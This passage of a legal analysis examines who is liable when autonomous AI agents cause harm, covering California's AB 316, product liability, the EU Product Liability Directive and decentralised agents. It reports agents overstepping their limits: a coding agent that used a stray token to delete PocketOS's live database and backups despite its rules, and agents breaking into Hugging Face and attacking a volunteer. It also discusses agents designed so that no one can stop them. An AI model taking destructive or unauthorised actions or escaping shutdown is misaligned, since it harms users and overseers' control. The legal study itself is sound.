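If the hobbyist gave the bot a password that let it write to the firm's database, the loss of data was foreseeable under almost any description of what happened. If the bot found a leaked password by itself, the hobbyist would argue that this was a break-in, which nobody expects a coding bot to commit. That argument is getting weaker, because people who start a software agent today know more about what these programs do than people who started one in 2024. The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was widely reported,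 and in August Vos mentioned a news story about a software agent in Australia that had improperly moved its user up the queue for gym classes.

A developer that sells a program on its ability to work alone can't easily claim to be surprised when it does. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* says a main message of the Taskforce's statement is that the more a system can do without people, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does alone. But A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce also doubted whether courts could impose liability on AI providers at the highest levels of autonomy without developing the law. Greater autonomy probably helps a claimant when the program's mistakes are of a familiar kind, but not when its behaviour is so strange that a developer can plausibly say nobody expected it.

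### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The governor approved the bill in October 2025.

The section covers systems that vary in their autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", so it would cover a bot that overwrites a database. The hobbyist used the bot, and the bot's authors developed the program around the model. A contributor whose code the bot merged has arguably modified the bot.

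A defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may offer evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". So the hobbyist can't tell a jury that the bot acted by itself, but can argue that nobody could have foreseen a coding bot writing to this database. Much of the same evidence would support both arguments.

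The wording is a little odd, because a defendant normally has to prove an affirmative defence, while causation and foreseeability are normally part of the plaintiff's case. A plaintiff might argue that the section shifts the burden of proof, but it does not clearly do so, and it creates no new duty of care.

The section may mainly affect how a jury divides the blame. A program is presumably not a "person or entity", so the jury can't assign 60% of the fault to it and leave the firm to collect only the other 40% from the hobbyist. The jury can still assign fault to the voters, the host or the firm. In California, each defendant at fault for an economic loss is generally liable for all of it except the victim's own share, so the firm has a strong reason to find at least one careless defendant who can pay.

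### The PocketOS deletion

Several people may have been careless in an April 2026 deletion involving PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* (2026) entry dates the incident to 24 April. PocketOS was using Cursor, an AI coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, and its host was Railway.

In a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, writes that the software agent was working in a test environment when a password problem stopped it. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found a token (a code that works like a password) in an unrelated file and used it to send Railway a single command. Nine seconds later, the live database and its backups were gone. Crane had created the token to manage domain names and didn't know that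 it could also delete data. The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

Crane blamed Cursor for guardrails that didn't work and Railway for deleting live data without asking for confirmation. Crane also wrote that every Railway token had unlimited power, but Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that narrower tokens existed and that the website had not made it obvious which to choose. Abdelwahab also acknowledged that deletions through Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while deletions by direct command, which the program used, were immediate.

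Each company could have done something, and each would have an answer:

| Company | What it could have done | What it might answer |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (operator) | Kept the token out of the program's reach and a recent backup somewhere else | Nobody warned it that a token for domain names could delete databases |
| Cursor (tool maker) | Blocked destructive commands in software | PocketOS left a powerful token where the program could find it |
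| Anthropic (model developer) | Trained the model to stop and ask | It supplied a general-purpose model, and others decided what the program could reach |
| Railway (host) | Delayed or confirmed deletions by direct command | The command came with a valid token, and its documentation warned that deletion was permanent |

Railway looks the most exposed to liability under the Hand formula. It already had a 48-hour delay in its dashboard and extended it to direct commands within days, so the precaution was probably a small burden. An American court would not usually let PocketOS use the later change to prove negligence, because judges don't want to discourage repairs. But the court could consider the dashboard delay, which existed before the accident, and what Railway knew. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about another database lost that month, an employee explained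 that direct commands bypassed the delay.

After the deletion, the program produced a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. The confession is poor evidence of why the program acted, because a model can write a convincing explanation afterwards without access to the real cause. The rules are better evidence. One prohibited destructive commands on the project's code unless the user asked for them, so whoever wrote it had foreseen something close to what happened.

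PocketOS had contracts with its suppliers, and the Taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes of this kind. Suppliers' standard terms often cap their liability. The rental businesses were PocketOS's customers and probably had no contract with Railway or Cursor, so they would have to sue those companies in negligence for lost business, a loss that courts are least willing to compensate.

Railway recovered the data within days, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). That left a much smaller loss to dispute, mainly the disruption and the time people spent reconstructing bookings.

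A court would also reduce PocketOS's damages for its own share of the fault. The same would apply to the small firm in the invented case if it kept no backup. If a court found the firm 25% responsible, its $400,000 claim would fall to $300,000. In a few American states, including Virginia and Maryland, a victim who was at all careless may recover nothing.

### Precautions that may count as reasonable care

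No single precaution is always enough, and a court would expect less of someone whose program can't reach anyone else's systems. An operator whose program can reach them should consider the following:

- Give the program the narrowest access that its task allows, and keep other passwords and tokens where it can't read them.
- Test changes on a copy before they touch live data.
- Require a person to approve deletions and other irreversible acts, through a step that the program can't complete itself.
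- Enforce important limits in the surrounding software. Crane's rules were written instructions, and the model didn't follow them.
- Keep a recent backup that the program's own access can't destroy.
- Read the developer's warnings and check that the model suits the task.
- Keep logs of what the program did and records of how the operator tested it.
- Watch for early errors, and stop the program when they appear.

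Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions may be a weaker safeguard than it seems. A person who approves 200 changes a day will soon stop reading them, and a court could reasonably ask how long each review took. Limits on what the agent can access don't depend on anyone's attention and are often cheaper.

### Whether fault is enough

Several writers think existing law can handle these cases. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2024) argues that tort law has always balanced safety against the benefits of new technology and can do so again. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the rule for companies that develop general-purpose models. The Taskforce thinks English judges can extend existing principles case by case.

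These writers are probably right that courts can reach a decision, but that decision may leave the victim with nothing. The Taskforce accepts that when nobody was at fault, the loss generally stays with whoever suffered it. Herbosch sees no need for a new legal regime, but thinks it would be better to spread such losses across society than to leave them with the victim.

Even with human review, one bot still has a small expected loss of $2,000 a year. If 10,000 people ran similar bots with the same care, the bots would wipe about 50 databases a year and cause $20 million in losses. If reasonable care required only review, none of the operators would have to pay. Courts applying a negligence rule ask whether each operator ran the bot carefully, but rarely whether it was worth running at all, and a hobby bot whose main benefit is amusement might not be worth running.

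Defenders of the fault rule can reply that careful people sometimes harm others without being liable. A driver who crashes after an unforeseeable heart attack, for example, is usually not liable. Potential victims can also protect themselves, and a small firm can back up its database more cheaply than 10,000 strangers can review their merges. This reply is persuasive for data, which people can copy. It is much less persuasive when the victim could have done little to prevent the harm, as with an injured pedestrian or someone like Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer whom a software agent attacked in an article.

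A fault rule can also make compensation depend on facts that have nothing to do with the victim. If human review had cost $6,500 a year instead of $5,000, the hobbyist would not have been careless to skip it. The bot would still have wiped the database, but the firm would have had no negligence claim unless it could find a cheaper precaution that the hobbyist had missed.

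## Product liability, and how a program that rewrites itself differs from ordinary software

Product liability would suit the small firm in the invented case because it is usually strict, so nobody would need to work out what human review should have cost. But the rule developed for physical goods, and software makers have mostly avoided liability under it.

### Why makers of ordinary software have seldom paid

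Most software comes with a licence, and most licences contain a disclaimer. Under the MIT licence, which covers ChaosBot's code and much other open-source software, users take the program "as is" and its authors accept no liability. Commercial licences often cap the maker's liability at the price of the software.

American courts usually enforce software licence terms that limit liability between businesses. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a building contractor used a program with a bug to prepare a bid, which came out $1.95 million too low. Other customers had already run into the same bug. The Washington Supreme Court still enforced the licence, which limited the contractor's recovery to the licence fee.

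A disclaimer doesn't bind strangers, but the economic loss rule has made it hard for them to recover. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines damaged only themselves, and the companies that had chartered the ships lost money on repairs and idle time. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer owes nothing in tort when its product harms only itself. Most software failures cost people money without breaking anything else, so courts can reject those claims for similar reasons. The firm would reply that the bot did destroy something else, the firm's database, but it would then have to argue again that data is property.

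Whether code is a product at all has also been doubtful. The American Law Institute's summary of product liability law defines a product mainly as tangible personal property. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. An appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, though it suggested in passing that faulty software might be. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers "any goods or electricity", which may not include a downloaded program.

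Despite these doubts, makers of physical goods can still be liable for the software in them. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million over the crash of a 2005 Toyota Camry after an expert who had studied Toyota's source code testified about faults in the throttle software.

The victim of an ordinary software bug can usually find out which release contained it and who published that release. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike could identify the file responsible, and knew that it had released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrawn it 78 minutes later. The company and its customers could still argue about issues such as how far the contracts limited claims, but they had no need to argue about which version had failed or who had made it.

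### What changes when the program alters itself

American courts generally judge a product as it was when the maker sold or distributed it. A claimant may show that one item differed from its intended design, that the design was unreasonably dangerous, or that the warnings were inadequate. In a design case, many states require the claimant to prove that the maker could have used a safer design.

Suppose the developers of the invented bot published version 1, and each merge made a new version. The bot wiped the database after 300 merges, when it was running version 301. An expert may find the fault by testing version 301, but the developers never saw that version, and tests of version 1 will show that it leaves databases alone.

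The firm's lawyer should therefore argue that version 1 was already defective, because it applied changes without testing them. The safer design would have been the same bot with a test stage. This argument gives the court a fixed version to examine and an identifiable group of makers.

It works less well if version 1 had a test stage and the 180th merge removed it, much as ChaosBot's voters once removed voting. The authors would say they supplied a reasonably safe program and other people made it unsafe. The firm could answer that a safe program would not have let voters remove the test stage. But anyone can delete anything from their own copy of an open-source program, so a court that fully accepted this answer would make the authors responsible for almost every copy.

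Courts have faced a similar problem with machinery. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker was injured when his hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a safe machine that the customer had made dangerous, even though the manufacturer knew about the alteration. The bot's authors would rely on this case. The firm would respond that the bot was designed to alter itself, whereas the moulding machine was altered by the customer.

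A program can also change its behaviour while its code stays the same. MJ Rathbun, for example, could edit its own "soul" document. Other programs keep notes on past tasks, or continue to train a model on the data they receive. The company that supplies the model may replace it with a newer one. None of these changes would appear in the code history, so an expert recreating the program as it ran on a particular day would also need its stored notes and the exact model.

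### *Garcia* and the AI LEAD Act

A 2025 American ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, makes it easier to argue that an AI program is a product. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had killed himself after long use of chatbots on the Character.AI app. The defendants included the company that made the app, its founders and Google. The company argued that strict product liability did not apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

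Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument on 21 May 2025 and let most of the case continue. Her order, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, treated the app as a product for claims that arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check would be a defect in the app, while an opinion expressed by a chatbot probably would not. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as extending the reasoning of earlier social media cases, in which courts looked at a platform's design and what it did.

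The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes from the rulings that existing law is flexible enough to deal with harm from AI. That conclusion relies heavily on an early decision, in which the judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

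The judge's distinction would favor the firm in the invented case, since overwriting a database doesn't express an idea. But the firm would struggle to find a defendant who is strictly liable. American strict product liability applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products, which excludes the hobbyist and probably the volunteers who wrote the bot. The company that built the AI model does sell it, but the maker of a sound component is usually liable only if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into the finished product. This company only sold a hobbyist access to a general-purpose model, whereas Garcia alleged a much closer relationship between Google and the app.

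Congress could replace some of this case law. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Their bill would classify AI systems as products and let victims sue developers in federal court for unsafe design, inadequate warnings and other defects. Those who deploy a system would take on a developer's liability if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it.

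This division makes sense when a company buys a finished system and either leaves it alone or tampers with it. It is harder to apply to the hobbyist, who wrote none of the 300 changes. The hobbyist could argue that the program modified itself as its developers intended, while the developers could argue that the hobbyist started the bot, opened the vote and left it running. Congress could settle this by holding whoever switches on self-modification responsible for the resulting changes, though a developer who turned it on by default should probably share that responsibility.

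### The European rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules and expressly includes software. It originally applied to products that reached the market after 9 December 2026, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", which includes products released on the 9th. The 1985 rules still govern products that reached the market earlier.

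A directive sets out what member states' laws must achieve, and each state then has to pass its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs. Twelve other states had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), while Austria still had only a ministry draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

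If a state misses the deadline, a victim there generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to sue the state for its delay. A lawyer should therefore check the relevant country's law before relying on the rules below.

The European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive, its proposal on the burden of proof in AI cases, but the proposal still has supporters. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about bringing it back.

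Under the new rules, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. Its developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own name on someone else's program. Information is not a product, and according to the preamble that includes "the mere source code of software". This distinction may be awkward to apply, because many programs run more or less directly from their source code.

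A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council explain that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". This is very close to the argument that version 1 was defective from the start. But a preamble guides judges without creating liability by itself, and under the main text the ability to learn is only one of the circumstances they must weigh, so the victim still has to show a defect.

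A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect probably appeared only after the product reached the market. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or when the manufacturer could have supplied an update necessary for safety but did not. A manufacturer has control if it can still send updates, or if it authorises or consents to someone else's modifications.

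A company that sold a self-modifying bot would probably have control over the merges even if strangers chose them, because it could send updates to the bot and had built the voting system the strangers used. The company might reply that it had merely made modification technically possible. The preamble accepts a similar argument from manufacturers whose products can connect to other companies' components, but the argument seems weaker when modification is the product's main feature.

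**Substantial modification.** Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. If no other safety rule sets the threshold, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
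- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

The preamble treats a substantial modification caused by an AI system's "continuous learning" like one made through an update. The modified product counts as reaching the market when the modification happens, which starts a new ten-year period for bringing claims. A program released in 2025 might therefore come under the new rules if it substantially changed itself in 2027.

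The definition fits one large change better than 300 small ones. If no single merge passes the threshold but version 301 is nothing like version 1, a court would have to decide whether to add the merges together. The definition's phrase "a modification" doesn't settle this. If a manufacturer foresaw in its risk assessment that the bot might turn into almost anything, the foreseeability condition could also make it harder to treat later changes as substantial. That would help whoever made the changes and leave the original manufacturer as the more obvious defendant.

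The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once the victim has presented a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the victim shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the victim shows that they are likely but would be excessively difficult to prove. The victim can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the requirement that states apply the same rules.

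These presumptions would help someone harmed by a program that rewrites itself, but the one for withheld evidence might not apply if the program erased its own logs. A defendant only has to disclose evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so the company may have nothing to disclose. The victim would then have to rely on a different presumption. A product is also presumed defective if another law required it to keep logs and it was not equipped to do so.

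Under the Directive, a manufacturer can't use a licence to limit its liability to an injured person, so the clause that defeated the contractor in *Mortenson* would not work. It also can't reduce its liability by blaming a third party, but a court can reduce the damages if the victim was also at fault.

A manufacturer may escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. States can depart from this defence in some circumstances, and Finland will continue to exclude it. The defence would rarely help the maker of a bot that merges untested code, since programmers have long known that untested code causes failures.

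The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Contributing to such software or putting it in a public repository doesn't make someone liable. The Directive does apply if suppliers charge for the software, or provide it in exchange for personal data that they use for more than improving its security or compatibility. A manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, even though the volunteers who wrote it are not.

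The exemption protects volunteers who could never afford the insurance, many of whom might otherwise stop publishing. But a free bot with access to other people's databases can do as much damage as a commercial one, and the exemption leaves that risk with victims unless a business has adopted the software.

### Who made version 301?

If the invented case is set in an EU country that has passed its law implementing the new rules, and the bot first appeared after those rules began to apply, the firm's lawyer must find a manufacturer who acted commercially.

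The volunteers developed version 1, and their decision to leave out a test stage is probably the best evidence of a defect. But they gave the bot away, so the open-source exemption protects them. It probably protects the voters too, since helping to choose what version 301 would contain was at most a contribution to free software.

The hobbyist is the most plausible manufacturer of version 301. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and the hobbyist set up the process that produced this version. But manufacturers are liable only for products that they place on the market or put into service, and both terms require a commercial activity. The hobbyist was neither selling the bot nor using it in a business, so a court could find that the hobbyist was the manufacturer and still reject the claim.

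The company that built the AI model is the only clearly commercial maker. It sells the model as software, and the model wrote the change that did the damage. If a component is itself a product, the preamble envisages claims against its maker even when someone else fitted it into another product without that product's manufacturer being involved. The claimant would need to prove that the model was defective, though, and people can't reasonably expect all the code a model writes to be safe to run untested. A component maker also has a defence if the finished product's design caused the defect, and here the design put the model's code straight into use.

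Version 301 has several possible makers, but probably none of them is liable under the Directive. The Directive does not cover the volunteers or the hobbyist because they were not acting commercially, and the model company can argue that the defect came from a design it had no part in.

In variant B, by contrast, a company operates the bot, a new program that it developed for its own use through a process it ran. If nobody had placed the bot on the market before, the company's first commercial use of it may count as putting it into service, and so may each later substantial modification. Januschewsky thinks that a business doesn't become a manufacturer just by using AI internally, and gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. That seems right for the tax adviser, who uses the product as supplied rather than developing a new program, as the company did.

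A court would probably care more that the company was running the bot for its business than that strangers voted for the changes or that the code was still free for anyone to copy, though the company might raise both points in its defense. The case against the company would be much clearer if it had rewritten the bot and sold it to customers. Januschewsky expects a business that modifies and sells an open-source project in this way to count as its manufacturer.

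### The customer database and the family photographs

Even in variant B, the firm gets nothing under the Directive for its customer database. Only humans ("natural persons") have a right to compensation, so a company can't claim for its own loss. If the firm is one self-employed person, the owner can claim, but the rules exclude data used for professional purposes. They also exclude property used only for professional purposes, so arguing that the bot damaged the disk in the office server would not help.

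This exclusion is stricter for data than for physical objects. If a defective charger burns a laptop that someone uses for both work and family life, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for any files on it that were also used for both. The European Parliament and Council wanted to avoid too many lawsuits over data.

To recover the $400,000, the firm would therefore have to claim in negligence or on another basis that national law allows. The new rules would also not have helped PocketOS or the car rental businesses that lost their bookings in April 2026, because all of that data was professional. Nor do the rules cover private users who lose only money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that companies selling software agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. If a shopping program ordered the wrong sofa, its owner would need a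 contract claim.

Suppose the invented bot wipes a private person's only copy of their family photographs instead of the firm's database. The rules cover this kind of damage, even if the victim never bought the bot. If the hobbyist runs the bot, the victim still has only a weak claim against the model company, because the bot has no commercial manufacturer. If the company in variant B runs it, the victim has a reasonable claim.

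The victim would argue that people are entitled to expect a program not to erase strangers' files, and that the company had let it run untested code. The company controlled the process, so it could not defend itself by showing that the dangerous change arrived only with the 300th merge. It also could not use the voters' mistakes to reduce the damages. If the faulty change was too difficult to find, the victim could show that a defect was likely and ask the court to presume one.

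The claim might not be worth much. The victim can recover the cost of restoring the photographs, so if a specialist retrieves them for $2,000, the claim is for about that amount. If a free backup exists, there may be no financial loss. If the photographs are permanently lost, the financial loss may still be close to zero, because family photographs rarely have a market price. The real loss is emotional, and national law determines whether a court can award money for it. German law normally allows such awards only for injuries to a person's body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination, so grief over lost photographs would not usually qualify unless it became a medically recognised illness.

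The new rules make small claims easier in one respect. Januschewsky notes that victims no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage. A single claim for the cost of data recovery may still not justify hiring a lawyer. If the company's bot had wiped the photographs of several thousand people, a consumer organisation could bring their claims together under the EU's rules on representative actions.

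## Agents run across many servers with no owner

Every claim so far has started from a server and the person or company paying for it. In variant C of the invented case, the bot runs on fifty volunteers' machines and is funded from a shared cryptocurrency wallet. This makes it a decentralised agent, a software agent that runs on machines belonging to many parties, none of whom can alter or stop it alone.

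People have proposed such programs since the early years of Bitcoin, mostly because they wanted services that nobody could corrupt or shut down. Some also hoped that nobody would be liable for them. American courts have mostly been unsympathetic, although one appeals court accepted in 2024 that some code has no owner.

### Programs that pay their own way

Bitcoin made it possible for a program to have money. Banks open accounts only for legal persons, but a program that holds the secret key to a bitcoin address can spend whatever is there.

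In 2011 the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell described a thought experiment called StorJ, a file storage service with no owner. Customers would pay in bitcoin to keep their files online, and the program would use the income to rent its own server. Once it had saved enough, it would rent another server and start a copy of itself there. Copies that set their prices badly would run out of money and disappear. Maxwell accepted that the program wouldn't be able to work out how to use a new host by itself, so it would pay people for that knowledge.

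Mike Hearn, another Bitcoin developer, applied the idea to vehicles in a 2013 talk. A driverless taxi would own itself, collect fares and pay for its own fuel and repairs. When there were too many taxis, some would park and wait for demand to recover. But a taxi would be hard to run without an owner, because it needs a registration plate and usually insurance.

In May 2014 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, published a guide to terms such as "autonomous agent" and "decentralised autonomous organisation" (DAO). (A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in matching copies, so that no single computer can rewrite it.) In his terms, an autonomous agent needs no particular person's involvement once it is running, and a computer virus is a simple example. A DAO also runs itself, but it has funds and hires people for work it can't do.

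The meaning of "DAO" has since changed. Most DAOs today are groups of people who manage shared funds through programs on a blockchain, usually by a vote of cryptocurrency token holders. The lawsuits about DAOs concern groups like these, which are much less autonomous than the DAOs Buterin described.

ChaosBot, which merged changes to its own code by vote, ran on only one low-tier cloud machine with a single processor core. Ecosyste.ms lists the titles of the project's earliest issues and proposals, and none suggests spreading the bot over several servers. The closest is "get rid of github", which drew 123 comments. Leaving GitHub would have ended that company's power over the bot, but the bot would still have had only one server.

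Large language models revived the idea of an agent with no owner. In 2024 the artist Andy Ayrey launched Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on Twitter and obtained $50,000 in bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its fans created a cryptocurrency that briefly reached a speculative value of $1 billion (Hu, Liu and Rong, *Trustless Autonomy*, 2025). Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the chatbot's assets, with a board of trustees to guide it. If he could arrange that, a person still had a good deal of control over the money.

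Software agents that support themselves seem to be rare. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of the field, lists self-funding agents among its emptiest categories. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public registry for software agents and found that most of the registered identities never became active. On Ethereum, 53% of registered identities lacked the expected link to a description of the agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes self-sustaining AI systems as an emerging prospect that still faces technical barriers.

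Some people want to remove those barriers. According to Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, some of them, including wealthy people, say they intend to release swarms of such programs. Their motives range from performance art to the belief that computation can never be unsafe.

### How the design works, and why people want it

A program needs computing power as well as money. Networks of privately owned computers now rent out their spare capacity for cryptocurrency, so a program with a funded wallet can buy it without a bank account. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that software agents bid for this capacity themselves and pay for it from their earnings.

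The owner of a rented machine could normally read the program's memory and steal the key to its wallet. Designers prevent this with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that the machine's owner can't inspect or alter. The processor can also issue a cryptographic proof of which program it is running. Blockchains are far too limited to run a large AI model, so the model runs in a sealed area or on a company's ordinary servers, and the blockchain mainly handles money and votes.

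Hu and colleagues interviewed thirteen people with experience deploying these programs and studied ten recorded talks. The main attraction was trust, because people who put money into a project worry less about its founders running off with the money if only the program holds the key. Some interviewees distrusted companies with central control. Another liked that a program could carry out a group's policy without anyone having to approve payments at 3 a.m. Xu adds that ordinary payment services charge too much for transactions worth a fraction of a cent.

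These good reasons to distrust a program's operator do not justify trusting the program itself. An AI model that makes mistakes will still make them inside a sealed processor, where they will be harder for people to correct. In an experiment called Spore.fun, pranksters flooded a software agent's Twitter feed with posts about a token until the agent's memory wrongly listed the token as its own. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a useful role for blockchains in payments between software agents, but acknowledges that they do not solve the problems of model risk, poor governance or legal responsibility.

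### Who can still stop it

When OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the models were still running on OpenAI's computers. Hyperdimensional points out that someone could have unplugged those computers as a last resort. A decentralised agent can't be shut off from one place, but several people usually keep some power over it.

| Who | What they lose | What they usually keep |
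|---|---|---|
| Launcher | The key to the program's wallet | Any means of stopping it that they built in |
| Code maintainers | The power to force an update on every machine | Influence, because most people install whatever the maintainers publish |
| Token voters | Nothing, since the design gives them their power | Votes on spending and on changes to the code |
| Hosts | The ability to see what the program is doing | The switch on their own machine |
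| AI model company | Everything, if the program uses a model that anyone can download | Otherwise, the power to close the account |
| Payment services | The power to block transfers on the blockchain | The power to refuse to exchange the coins for ordinary money |
| Website operators | Users who know how to reach the program directly | Everyone else |

One developer interviewed by Hu and colleagues said that, for now, "most agents (will) collapse when you cut off data feeds or API access". (An API is the channel through which one program uses another company's service.) Spore.fun had a kill switch that stopped a software agent if the market value of its token kept falling for two weeks. Another developer described a coin that other people had launched but that the developer's team could switch off, "so legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". A court would probably find this a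 sensible way to think about control, although it is a developer's opinion and not a ruling.

In variant C, the bot's weak point is its commercial AI model. The company that supplies it will want an account and payment details, so one of the volunteers has probably given it a name and a card number. The volunteers could switch to a model that anyone can download, but they would need more powerful machines to run a good one, and the wallet would have to cover the cost.

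People can even overrule a blockchain. In 2016 investors put about $150 million into a fund called The DAO, and an attacker used a flaw in its code to take roughly a third of the money. Most of the people running Ethereum then installed new software that returned the funds. This drastic remedy divided the community, and nobody would repeat it to recover a small firm's $400,000.

### When token holders become partners

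In California, as in most American states, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, whether or not they meant to form a partnership. Each general partner is normally liable for all of the partnership's debts, so a creditor can collect the whole sum from one of them. That partner must then try to recover the others' shares.

Two of the leading cases arose from bZx, a cryptocurrency lending and trading project. In 2021 its founders transferred control of the project from their company to a DAO. One founder told the community that if regulators asked for compliance, the founders could do nothing, because "we've given it all to the community".

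That November, a hacker tricked one of the project's developers with a phishing email and stole about $55 million. Christian Sarcuni and other users, who had together lost about $1.7 million, sued for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), a federal judge in California let the claim continue against the founders and two investors on the theory that holders of the voting tokens were partners. This is the nearest precedent for the small firm in the invented case because the claim was for negligence. But the users had entrusted their money to the project, while the firm had no connection with the bot.

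The DAO changed its name to Ooki DAO, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, accused it of offering illegal trading. The founders and their company settled for $250,000 in September 2022. The CFTC then sued the DAO itself, and a judge let the agency deliver the lawsuit through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post in its online forum. No one answered for the DAO, so the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The judge imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO to shut down its website.

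The CFTC counted as members only those token holders who had voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, dissented, partly because this rule would discourage people from taking part in governance. Under the rule, a small holder who voted against the illegal business would be liable, but a large holder who never voted would not.

Judge Vince Chhabria's ruling in *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) may be a better test. Lido takes deposits of ether, uses them to help verify transactions on Ethereum, and keeps 5% of the rewards. According to the complaint, it was using more than $30 billion in deposits, had more than 70 employees, and collected about $50 million a year in fees. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 Lido tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. He sued, claiming that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities and that four investment firms were liable as its partners.

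The founders lived abroad or at unknown addresses, and Lido did not respond. Token holders then received a proposal on Goverland, a website for DAO votes, requesting 200,000 DAI, a cryptocurrency designed to stay at about a dollar. The money would pay a company called Dolphin and its lawyers to seek a dismissal, since the court might otherwise rule against Lido by default.

Dolphin argued that Lido was software that ran without human management, and that its votes were merely "polls". Chhabria replied that the alleged actions were those of "an entity run by people", which had a treasury and hired staff. Dolphin's own request to Lido's token holders for a legal budget supports Chhabria's view, because software that ran without human management would not need to ask them for money.

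The judge then asked which investors could meaningfully take part in running the business. Paradigm had bought 100 million tokens, 10% of the total, and had allegedly guided the project's development. Andreessen Horowitz had spent $70 million and promised to take part in governance. Dragonfly had spent $25 million and had used its tokens to vote for selling more tokens to itself. The judge let the claims against all three continue, but dismissed the claim against Robot Ventures because the complaint showed only that it had bought tokens and received some praise.

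It didn't matter that none of the investors controlled Lido alone, or that they had no explicit agreement to share profits. The companies the founders had registered didn't help either, because they only ran a website and disclaimed any control over Lido.

These rulings are narrower than some token holders fear. None of the three ordered an individual voter to pay. The judges in *Sarcuni* and *Samuels* had to assume the allegations were true, and no defendant contested the allegations in the Ooki case. Chhabria left open who Lido's partners were, saying the evidence might show a group as narrow as the founders or as broad as everyone who held a token.

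### Code that no one can own

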